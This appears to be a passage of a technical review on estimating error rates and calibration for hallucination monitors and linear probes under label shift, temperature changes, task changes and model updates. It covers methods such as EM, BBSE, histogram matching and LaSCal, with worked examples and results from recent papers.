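| Retinopathy, 90% healthy | None | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| | Bias-corrected | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | None | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
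| | Bias-corrected | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |

The first three rows show the usual pattern. EM was the worst of the three methods without calibration, temperature scaling barely helped, and adding the constants made EM the best by a factor of about four. But when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%, EM was already the most accurate without calibration (those trials used only 500 labelled images). Under a mild shift on CIFAR-100, the regularised method stayed ahead.

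A calibration method can have a low expected calibration error and still be a poor choice before EM. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of held-out labels was a better predictor than calibration error of how much a method would help. They attribute the difference to the usual calculation of calibration error, which uses only the class with the highest score and can miss a consistent bias in the others.

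They also estimate $\pi_{\text{old}}$, an input to EM, by averaging the calibrated scores on held-out source data instead of counting source labels. The two methods give the same value when the scores have no overall bias. Otherwise, EM started from the label count will estimate a shift even if the target is identical to the source, as in the table with doubled odds. On the retinopathy data with 50% healthy eyes, temperature scaling followed by EM lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 65 percentage points when they counted labels, and raised it by about 2 when they averaged scores.

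In the example with doubled odds, the source scores average 0.61, and EM started from that average estimates a target error rate of 0.35. The true rate is 0.25, but the estimate implies that the odds of error have fallen to 0.35 of their source value, close to the correct one-third. Averaging the source scores therefore limits the damage from their bias, though the corrected probabilities remain too high until someone fixes the constant that doubles the odds.

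### Two later assessments of EM

Esuli and colleagues tested EM because it had brought no measurable improvement in earlier experiments on sorting documents for review. They used a large collection of texts, several kinds of classifier and many sizes of shift. EM improved both the base rate estimates and the individual probabilities when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or uncalibrated scores, it often made both worse, and it converged slowly or failed to converge within their limit of 1,000 rounds.

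A hallucination monitor has two classes, so only the calibration condition is in doubt. Esuli and colleagues note that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, tends to give reasonably calibrated scores. They also object that Saerens and colleagues judged the corrected probabilities by classification accuracy. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same classification, so accuracy can improve while many of the probabilities remain poor.

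*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) tested the effect of a wrong constant term. It simulated a classifier with an AUROC of 0.86 and added a bias of between 0 and 5 to the log-odds of every score. A bias of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a bias of 5 multiplies them by about 148. Before running EM, the study recalibrated the scores on 1,000 labelled cases, using a method that fits a constant for each class. EM's accuracy did not suffer, which is consistent with the example because recalibration had already corrected for the bias. The result therefore supports combining calibration with EM, but is not evidence that EM tolerates bias by itself.

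On real data, including virus sequences, product reviews and film reviews, EM gave intervals almost as narrow as those of the Bayesian method proposed by Igiraneza and colleagues, and EM's point estimates were often closer to the truth.

### How far hallucination scores are from probabilities

Many hallucination monitors output scores between 0 and 1 that nobody has fitted to labels. Cherif measured the calibration of six such methods, none of which uses activations, on 600 answers from four small models. About 57% of the answers were wrong.

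| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Entailment model checks the claims | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Model rates its own answer | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Second model as judge (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Comparison with retrieved documents (reversed) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Cherif reversed the scores for three methods because they were originally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Five of the six methods have errors more than twice as large as the example monitor's error of 0.16 when its base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the change in the base rate would be the smaller problem for those five.

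EM would underestimate the error rate if it were run on the scores based on agreement. When Cherif sorted the answers into eight equal groups by score, the average score for being wrong ranged from 0.07 in the lowest group to 0.43 in the highest, while the actual share of wrong answers ranged from 36% to 73%. Every group's average is below the overall error rate of 57%, so if an operator ran EM on those averages with 0.57 as the source base rate, the estimated error rate would be zero, even on the same 600 answers.

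Semantic entropy, by contrast, gives fairly well calibrated scores, but they are nearly the same for right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.527). The likelihood therefore barely changes with the base rate, and EM needs an enormous sample to estimate it.

Cherif pooled three sets of questions with error rates of 2.5%, 74% and 93%, so even a low overall calibration error would not mean that the scores are calibrated for any one set. Thresholds tuned for the highest F1 on the set with 93% errors averaged an F1 of 0.85 there but 0.06 on the set with 2.5% errors, where flagging every answer would have given about 0.05.

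Probes trained by logistic regression seem to start out better calibrated: Xi and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.014 in one setting. For scores based on sampling or a judge, developers need to fit Platt scaling on labelled source answers before EM is worth trying.

### Matching the histogram of scores

Distribution matching avoids the need for calibrated scores by using histograms. The developer sorts the scores of labelled source answers into bins, separately for wrong and correct answers. The operator does the same with the unlabelled target scores and looks for the mix of the two source histograms that comes closest to the target's. The monitor with normally distributed scores gives these histograms:

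| Score | Source, wrong answers | Source, correct answers | Target, base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4.8% | 50.7% | 39.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Above 0.8 | 50.7% | 4.8% | 16.3% |

Mixing one part wrong answers with three parts correct answers reproduces the last column. The middle bin contributes nothing to the estimate, because it holds the same share of the wrong answers as of the correct ones. But unlike an alarm count, it can reveal that something other than the base rate has changed. For example, no mix could put 60% of the target scores in the middle bin.

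With real samples the fit is never exact, so the operator has to choose a measure of distance. Igiraneza and colleagues describe HDy, which minimises the Hellinger distance between the histograms, and DyS, a generalisation that allows other measures. When they biased the scores, both methods lost accuracy and their intervals contained the true value less often, because the bins were of equal width. A large bias pushes most scores into the last bin, where the histogram can no longer distinguish them. Their own method was unaffected when each bin held the same number of labelled answers, because adding a constant to the log-odds doesn't change the order of the scores. They found that eight bins were enough, and that with 16 or 32 the intervals sometimes became too narrow.

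The other estimators are also forms of distribution matching. The corrected count matches a histogram with two bins, alarm and no alarm. The version of BBSE that uses average scores matches the mean. Maximum likelihood matches the whole distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure based on log-probabilities) as the distance, and EM replaces the source histograms with calibrated scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues set out this common framework in 2020. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) explain that the confusion matrix provides the calibration in BBSE, while EM depends on a separate calibration step. Both approaches need labelled source data.

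### Updating the base rate one output at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies less on exact probabilities. It starts with the outputs on which the classifier is most confident and uses the share of each class among their predicted labels as a first estimate. It then takes the remaining outputs one at a time, from most to least confident. For each, it corrects the probabilities using the current estimate, adds the most likely class to the tally and updates the estimate. Finally, it corrects the probabilities for every output using the final estimate and recounts the labels.

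On CIFAR-10 with a moderate shift, after bias-corrected calibration on 2,500 labelled images, the incremental method estimated the class weights with a mean squared error of 0.0006, compared with 0.0012 for EM and 0.0015 for regularised BBSE. It also beat EM on handwritten digits after the same calibration. With no calibration or only temperature scaling, regularised BBSE usually beat both the incremental method and EM on CIFAR-10, so the incremental method still needs calibration.

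The method is a doubtful choice for hallucination monitors because it assumes that the classifier is confident about most outputs and almost always right about those. That is reasonable for photographs of ten kinds of object, but the example monitor is right about 80% of the time and equally confident about every output. All 100 outputs would therefore enter the first tally, and the final estimate would be 0.35, the uncorrected alarm rate, with the same bias that the corrected count was designed to remove.

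Zhang and colleagues also found that, under extreme shifts, correcting the probabilities for a new base rate raised overall accuracy slightly but greatly lowered average recall across the classes, because the classifier found fewer members of the rare classes. This happened whichever method they used to estimate the base rate. A hallucination monitor corrected for a low error rate will likewise miss more of the remaining errors if its threshold on the corrected probabilities stays the same.

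### Estimating calibration error without target labels

An operator who has estimated the new base rate may want to know how far off the old scores are. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, show how to estimate this without target labels. For each bin of scores, they estimate the share of target outputs that are wrong:

$$\text{share wrong in bin} = \frac{w_{\text{wrong}}\times\text{share of source outputs that are wrong and in the bin}}{\text{share of target outputs in the bin}}$$

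$w_{\text{wrong}}$ is the new base rate divided by the old one and can be estimated with EM or BBSE. In the example, it is 0.5. Wrong answers with alarms made up 40% of the source outputs, and alarms make up 35% of the target outputs, so the estimated share of wrong answers among those with alarms is 0.5 × 0.40 / 0.35, or 0.57. Among answers without alarms, it is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.65, or 0.08. The estimated calibration error of the old scores is then 0.16, the same value an operator with labels would have measured.

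LaSCal then applies temperature scaling to the target scores, using the temperature that minimises the estimated error. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on photographs, including camera-trap pictures of wild animals, and on Amazon reviews. The classes were unequal in size in the source data and equal in the target data. Averaged over models, LaSCal's calibration error was lower than or about the same as that of the best other method. EM with bias-corrected calibration came second overall.

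Temperature scaling is unsuitable for a monitor with two classes. When errors become rarer, both scores in the example need to go down, but a temperature moves them in opposite directions, either towards 0.5 or away from it. If the operator minimises the squared error, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. The odds correction lowers both scores. The error estimate is still useful because it works with any recalibration method.

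The estimate is reliable only if the label shift assumption holds. In the earlier case, half the answers are still wrong, and the alarm rate is 0.35 only because the operating point has changed, so that the monitor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The true share of wrong answers is then 0.86 among alarms and 0.31 among the rest, and the old scores have a calibration error of 0.09. EM would still estimate a base rate of 0.25, and correcting the scores to match would raise their calibration error to 0.25, while the label-free estimate of that error would be zero.

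## Whether temperature and task change only the error rate

The corrected count, BBSE and EM all assume label shift, meaning that the scores within each class keep their old distribution. Most evidence that these estimators work comes from tests that deliberately create label shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that researchers usually take one labelled collection and draw test samples from it with anything from 0% to 100% positives. The assumption holds in these tests because the items in each class always come from the same pool. It may not hold when the temperature rises or the task changes, depending on what the monitor takes as input.

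### Temperature and pre-answer probes

A pre-answer probe gives a question the same score at every temperature because it reads the activations at the last prompt token, which the model computes before temperature affects sampling.

If an operator raises the temperature while users keep asking the same kinds of question, the distribution of scores stays the same, and so do the alarm rate and the likelihood that EM maximises. Any estimator that uses only the scores must then return the old base rate, even if the error rate has changed. Suppose a higher temperature raises the error rate in the running example from 0.50 to 0.65. The monitor still flags half of the answers, so the corrected count is still (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 0.50. More data can't help, and a test that compares alarm rates will find no shift.

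Under label shift, the alarm rate would have risen to 0.59. It didn't, so the monitor's true-positive rate or false-positive rate must have changed. How they change depends on which answers become wrong. The next table shows the case where the higher temperature turns 30% of the correct answers into errors, whether or not the monitor had flagged them.

| 1,000 answers | Wrong, flagged | Correct, flagged | Wrong, unflagged | Correct, unflagged |
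|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| After | 430 | 70 | 220 | 280 |

The false-positive rate is still 0.20, but the true-positive rate has fallen to 0.66. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong has risen from 0.20 to 0.44.

If the operator learns the true error rate of 0.65 from another source and applies the odds correction, the score for alarms becomes 0.88, close to the true share of 0.86. The score for the rest becomes 0.32, much lower than the true share of 0.44. This happens because the correction multiplies the odds of both scores by the same factor, while the higher temperature changed the true odds by a different factor in each group.

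The probabilities can become inaccurate even if the error rate stays the same. In an earlier example, a model at a higher temperature corrected 12% of its wrong answers but got 12% of its right answers wrong. If these changes are unrelated to the probe's alarms, the true-positive rate falls to 0.73 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.27. The estimated base rate of 0.50 is still correct, but only 73% of alarms are for actual errors, rather than 80%.

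This argument applies only to activations that the model computes before it samples any text. In a conversation, the prompt contains the model's earlier answers, which depend on the temperature. The probe that scored York runs after the model writes its reasoning, so a different temperature might have changed that reasoning. A new task also changes the prompts, which changes the scores of a pre-answer probe.

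### How a changed operating point biases the estimate

Let $\Delta_{\text{TPR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{FPR}}$ be the changes in the monitor's two rates between source and target. The alarm rate in the target is

$$a = \pi\,(\text{TPR}+\Delta_{\text{TPR}}) + (1-\pi)\,(\text{FPR}+\Delta_{\text{FPR}})$$

An operator who doesn't know about the changes subtracts the old FPR and divides by the old TPR − FPR. The terms without a $\Delta$ then give the true base rate $\pi$, and the remaining terms are the bias:

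$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{\pi\,\Delta_{\text{TPR}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{FPR}}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the pre-answer probe in the table, this is 0.65 × (−0.138) / 0.60 = −0.15, which is the gap between the estimate of 0.50 and the true value of 0.65.

Suppose that in a new setting the example monitor flags 90% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones, and that a quarter of the answers are wrong. Because the operator is still using the old rates, the estimate has a bias of (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.05) / 0.60, or about 0.10, and the estimated error rate is 0.35 instead of 0.25. That is more than the 7-point margin of sampling error that the same monitor had with 1,000 target outputs, and collecting more outputs won't reduce the bias. The estimate is wrong even though the monitor has become better at separating wrong answers from correct ones, with TPR − FPR rising from 0.60 to 0.65.

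When errors are rare, nearly all of the bias comes from the false-positive rate. At a true base rate of 0.05, the same changes give an estimate of 0.14. The five-point rise in the false-positive rate accounts for 0.08 of the excess, and the ten-point rise in the true-positive rate for less than 0.01. The bias is also larger for weak monitors, because the denominator is smaller. If the source true-positive and false-positive rates had been 0.55 and 0.45, the same changes would have turned a true 0.25 into an estimate of 0.88.

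### Monitors that score the finished answer

A post-answer monitor's scores can change with temperature, because the model gives different answers at different temperatures. The monitor's AUROC provides a simple check on the label shift assumption, because it depends on the score distributions of the two classes but not on how common each class is. If the AUROC changes with temperature by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false.

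The largest test of this kind is in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which put 8,000 factual questions to three models at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. The score for each answer was the average log-probability of its tokens. From the lowest temperature to the highest, accuracy fell for every model on both sets of questions, and AUROC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA:

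| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.620 | 0.664 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3-8B, not instruction-tuned | 0.751 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.857 |

Temperature changed both the effective threshold and AUROC, although before the experiment it was expected to change only the threshold. The scores shifted steadily, so that a fixed cut-off accepted fewer answers as correct. For the two Llama models on TriviaQA, the spread of correct answers' scores relative to that of wrong answers' scores also changed. An operator who estimated the error rate from alarms at a fixed cut-off, or by matching old histograms, would therefore have been using out-of-date reference values.

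This result applies to token probabilities. Temperature directly changes these probabilities, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* attributes the higher AUROC to temperature spreading them out, not to any gain in knowledge. A probe takes activations as input instead, so its AUROC need not change in the same way.

Grading errors may also explain part of the rise. A human check of 1,200 gradings put the rate of missed matches, which are correct answers marked wrong, at 30.1%. The study treats these as harmless for comparisons between temperatures because the same questions produce the same wordy answers each time. But if the number of mislabelled answers stays roughly constant while real errors increase, the mislabelled ones make up a smaller share of the answers marked wrong at high temperatures. The measured AUROC would then rise even if the score distributions of truly wrong and truly correct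 answers did not change.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, tested a monitor that does use the model's internal activity. When the model processes a token, each attention head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from it. For each token, the method averages the weights the token receives from later tokens and subtracts the weight it gives itself. The largest of these values from each head go into a logistic regression.

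To rule out an effect of the base rate, Binkowski and colleagues drew ten samples of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions at each temperature, with 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers in each sample. The AUROC still rose with temperature, both for their method and for two other methods based on attention. They suggest that hallucinations at higher temperatures may differ in character.

However, they trained a new probe at each temperature, so the experiment shows that wrong answers became easier to separate from correct ones, but not how a probe trained at one temperature performs at another. AUROC also doesn't always rise with temperature. In their wider results, which don't balance the classes, they compare temperatures 0.1 and 1.0 on six sets of questions. For two Llama models, AUROC was higher at 1.0 in nine of the twelve comparisons and lower in three. The biggest change was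 a fall, from 0.779 to 0.693, for Llama-3.2-3B on Natural Questions.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) reports a detector whose AUROC hardly depends on temperature. The detector computes the gradient for the last block of the network, which describes how the weights there would have to change to make the model's answer more probable. It then adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and computes the gradient again. The score is the size of the original gradient multiplied by a measure of how much the noise changes its direction. The idea is that a well-supported fact should be stable under noise, while a memorised error should not.

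Liew and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and describe the changes in AUROC as marginal. On TriviaQA, however, AUROC was 0.037 higher at temperature 1.0 (0.850) than in their main experiment at 0.1 (0.813). In the signal-detection study, AUROC for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B rose by a similar amount, 0.035, over the same range, although the two papers describe their results differently.

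Even a constant AUROC would not establish label shift. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, suppose a new setting adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every score. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either. But at the old threshold, the true-positive rate rises to 0.87 and the false-positive rate to 0.29, and the corrected count gives a base rate of 0.40 when the true rate is 0.25.

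A direct test would train one probe on answers from a single temperature and apply it, with its threshold fixed, to labelled answers from several others. None of these three experiments did that. They show that the label shift assumption fails for token probabilities and make it doubtful for internal signals, but they don't measure how large the bias would be for an ordinary probe.

### Different kinds of wrong answer

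A post-answer probe reads the activations at an answer's tokens, which depend on the text of the question and answer, not on the temperature at which the model sampled those tokens. The same answer to the same question therefore gets the same score and the same label at any temperature. Temperature can change the distribution of scores among wrong answers, or among correct ones, only by changing which of those answers the model gives or in what proportions.

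If wrong answers fall into several kinds, the overall true-positive rate is an average over them:

$$\text{TPR} = \sum_k (\text{share of wrong answers that are of kind } k)\times\text{TPR}_k$$

Suppose the example monitor catches 70% of the errors that the model repeats every time someone asks the question, and 95% of those that vary between attempts. If 60% of the errors are repeated ones, the monitor catches 80% of all errors. If that share falls to 20%, it catches 90%, even though its catch rate for each kind hasn't changed.

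The same can happen with correct answers. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the answers the model reliably gets right and 60% of those it gets right by luck. If lucky answers grow from 20% to 30% of correct answers, the false-positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.25. With both changes together, the operator again estimates an error rate of 0.35 when the true rate is 0.25.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how much detectability differs between repeated and varying errors in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked four models questions from three datasets, repeating each question three times, and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the answers was right. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers agreed, and "Flickering" otherwise. One model gave baseball as the athlete Masahito Noto's sport all three times, when the right answer is football. The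 question of who composed the music for *The Mission* produced three different wrong answers.

Disagreement between the answers separated Flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For Ghost errors, the range was 0.34 to 0.55, close to guessing. But the comparison is largely circular, because disagreement also defines the two groups. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups and switched to other measures. The AUROC gap between the groups shrank to 0.13 to 0.29 when they compared the wording of the full responses, and to 0.08 to 0.26 when they compared the meaning of the responses.

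Those measures still compare the same three answers with one another. A stricter test used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which write by filling in masked text over many steps. The detector used only information about how a single answer had formed. For LLaDA, the gap was still about 0.09 to 0.12 on all three datasets. For Dream, the gap was in the same direction but was statistically significant on only one dataset. The results support a real difference in detectability, but a much smaller one than in the raw figures. They come from signals other than activation probes.

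Liew and colleagues made a similar distinction and found a less regular pattern. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently over five samples, so every remaining error was one the model repeated. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of their gradient-based detector for Llama-3-8B fell from 0.813 on all questions to 0.719 on this subset. On two other datasets, it barely changed for Llama-3-8B and rose for Llama-2-7B. Repeated errors are therefore harder for some monitors than for others, and a developer can't infer the size of the effect from results with another detector.

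The proportions of error types vary with the dataset and the model. Ghost errors made up 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's hallucinations on TriviaQA and 59% on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known things. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed between 62% and 67% across the three datasets. The model mattered more than the dataset. On 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, 181 errors were Ghosts for LLaDA and Flickering for Dream, while only 17 were Flickering for LLaDA and Ghosts for Dream. Updating a model can also change how easily its errors are detected. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* that fine-tuning improved accuracy by only a few percentage points but raised some detectors' AUROC by up to about 0.14.

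Darshan and colleagues did not vary the temperature, but other evidence suggests that it also changes the proportions of repeated and varying errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, models repeated their confident mistakes much less often at higher temperatures, so a larger share of errors should be the varying kind. If a monitor detects that kind more easily, its true-positive rate will rise. This would fit the higher AUROC that Binkowski and colleagues found with balanced classes.

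### The detector's own sampling temperature

A detector that compares several sampled answers involves two temperatures, one for the answer the user sees and one for the samples. An operator can change either without changing the other.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature of the sampled responses. Their detector drew ten responses to each question and fed the responses' token probabilities and differences in meaning into a classifier. On AmbigQA, which contains ambiguous questions, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.700 at temperature 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.634 to 0.706. Each set had only about 200 questions, so the rise on HotpotQA could be noise, but the fall on AmbigQA is probably too large to be noise.

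The rise on HotpotQA may have occurred because more randomness gave the detector more disagreement to measure. All the responses had the same meaning on 79% of questions, down from 89%. Disagreement is less useful on ambiguous questions, because several answers can be correct. For an AmbigQA question about how many members a criminal jury has, the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction.

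The detector's sampling temperature is part of the monitor, like its threshold, so changing it calls for a new calibration. But keeping it fixed can hide a change in the error rate, because semantic entropy depends on the question and the detector's own samples, not on the answer shown to the user. If an operator raises the temperature of the shown answers from 0.3 to 1 and leaves the detector's at 1, the distribution of semantic entropy stays the same. Every estimate based on it will stay at the old base rate, as with a pre-answer probe.

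A detector that compares the shown answer with the samples can avoid this. CoCoA, which Pawar and colleagues tested, multiplies the model's uncertainty about the shown answer by that answer's average difference in meaning from the samples. Its score can change when a higher temperature produces an unusual answer, but the scores within each class may not keep their old distribution.

### A change of task

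A new task changes the questions as well as the answers, so it can alter any monitor's scores. An experimenter can study such changes separately from the base rate by keeping the share of wrong answers fixed. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) did this by pairing each medical exam question with one correct and one wrong answer, so that exactly half the answers in every test set were wrong. Under label shift, the distribution of scores should then have been the same for every test set.

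They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of that prompt. The training questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On new MedQA questions the average AUROC was 0.775. It fell by the following amounts when one thing about the test set changed:

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
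|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style (patient's language, clinical notes, casual) | 0.10 |
| Question set: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Question set: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC fell to only 0.52 to 0.60. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA without changing the answers, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56. They also calculated that the combined effect of specialty and writing style was too small to explain the drop. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. If so, the true-positive rate fell because MedMCQA contained a different kind of wrong answer.

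The effect on an estimated error rate could be large. On MedQA, the probes classified about 70% of answers correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the TPR was 0.70 and the FPR 0.30, and that they become 0.55 and 0.45 on MedMCQA, which roughly matches the AUROC there. If 25% of the MedMCQA answers were wrong, a count corrected with the MedQA rates would give an error rate of 44%. If 5% were wrong, it would give 39%. If 50% were wrong, as in the experiment, the effects of the lower TPR and higher FPR would cancel and the estimate would be right, so a test with balanced classes can make the estimator look more accurate than it is.

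The probabilities were poor throughout, with an average calibration error of 0.34 across the four models and four writing styles. That is about twice the example monitor's error when its base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Platt scaling on 10% of the questions lowered the average to 0.135. Part of the original error is unrelated to any shift, because each probe had very many weights but only 800 training statements, and the average includes the textbook style on which the probes were trained.

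The thresholds are clearer evidence that style has an effect. For one model, the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, although the facts and the base rate were the same. These thresholds are noisy because each style had only about 200 statements, but an operator who set a threshold on textbook prose and applied it to clinical notes could get a very different operating point.

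These experiments used answers from exam authors, whereas a hallucination monitor has to judge a model's own answers. Results with generated answers also show large differences between tasks. In Pawar and colleagues' study, all ten sampled responses had the same meaning, and therefore zero semantic entropy, for 39% of the hallucinated AmbigQA questions and 99% of those about synthetic financial texts. A monitor that flags any semantic entropy above zero could therefore catch at most 61% of the errors on AmbigQA and 1% on the financial texts.

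Changing the task can even reverse the direction of a score. Liew and colleagues tested EigenScore, an existing method that samples several answers and measures how much the model's hidden states vary between them. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.78 across three models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.35 to 0.39, so wrong answers usually scored lower than correct ones. An operator who kept the calibration from TriviaQA might mistake a rise in errors for an improvement.

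A new task can also bring covariate shift, and correcting for label shift then makes the estimate worse. If the example monitor flags 35% of the answers in a new task, those same alarms correspond to an error rate of 0.25 under label shift but 0.41 if the old scores are still correct probabilities.

González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and tested six quantification methods, including plain counting. They found that many methods known to cope with a changed base rate did not necessarily cope with other kinds of shift, and that none was robust to all of them. An operator therefore has to find out which kind of shift has occurred, because choosing a better general-purpose estimator won't avoid the problem.

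The probe that Xi and colleagues moved from TriviaQA to EntityQuestions is a likely case of covariate shift. The true error rate rose from 27% on TriviaQA to 73% on EntityQuestions. The probe's calibration error on EntityQuestions was only 0.014, so the plain average of its scores would have been within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. EM would have overestimated the rate. At an estimate of 73%, EM multiplies the odds of every score by about 7, which pushes the average of the corrected scores well above 73%, and the next estimate is higher still.

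## What a model update does to a fixed probe and threshold

Unlike a change of temperature, a model update changes the activations that a given text produces, because it replaces the network's weights. A probe multiplies those activations by its own weights, which were fitted to the old model, so its scores can change even if the new model gives exactly the same answers.

If an update moves the average activation by $d$, a linear probe's average log-odds moves by $w^\top d$. A shift that is the same for every answer leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but pushes some answers across the threshold. In relative terms, the false-positive rate changes most at strict thresholds. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution and the update adds half a standard deviation to each. A false-positive rate of 20% then rises to 37%, less than double, while a rate of 1% more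 than triples, to 3.4%.

### The ranking survives and the threshold fails

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on linear probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. Their main results cover 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts, making 18 cases in total.

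The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the cases:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
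| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B instruction-tuned, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is slightly larger because it averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) The detection rate doubled, since the update also pushed more harmful prompts over the threshold. But if 1% of prompts were harmful, precision would fall from 28% to 5%. An operator who calculated the corrected count using the old rates would conclude that 38% of prompts were harmful.

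In the last row, the probe failed in the opposite way, missing most of the harmful prompts and raising almost no false alarms. If 10% of prompts were harmful, the corrected count would put the share at about 4%. An operator who tracked only AUROC would not have noticed either failure.

In nine of the 18 cases, the update gave a base model its first instruction tuning, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. Among the other nine, it doubled in two and fell in one. The training itself may not explain this difference, because in most of the first-tuning cases Shire and Kim gave the tuned model plain text without its usual chat format, and in one case the format changed together with the model. However, they cite an anonymous paper, under review since October 2026, that found a similar difference, with updates to already post-trained models moving the threshold less than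 updates to base models.

A looser threshold, set to give 5% false positives, helped somewhat, but the false positive rate still changed by a factor of two or more in six of the 18 cases.

### Shift and stretch

Shire and Kim found that two numbers account for most of the change. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores on the old model, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those on the new one. Their two-moment model turns each old score $s$ into

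$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\,(s-\mu_0)$$

The transformation shifts the score distribution and stretches or narrows it, but keeps its shape. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of transformed scores at or above the old threshold. If the scores are normally distributed and the old threshold gave a 1% false-positive rate, shifting them up by half a standard deviation raises the rate to 3.4%, stretching the distribution by 20% raises it to 2.6%, and doing both raises it to 6.4%.

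Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any test scores. The full model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of them, and a shift alone did so in 46. Many of these combinations had hardly changed, so they were easy to fit. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 17 and the shift alone in 9. The full model explains changes after an update rather than forecasting them, because $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ come from scores on the updated model.

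An operator can still use the idea as a check. After an update, the operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and compares two normal tails at the old threshold $T$:

$$\frac{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1-\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shire and Kim's check raised a warning when this ratio was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, it caught 92% of those whose false-positive rate had actually doubled or halved and passed 90% of the rest. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well. A check based on AUROC caught 2%. A general test for any change in the score distribution caught 97%, but also raised a warning on almost half of the harmless updates.

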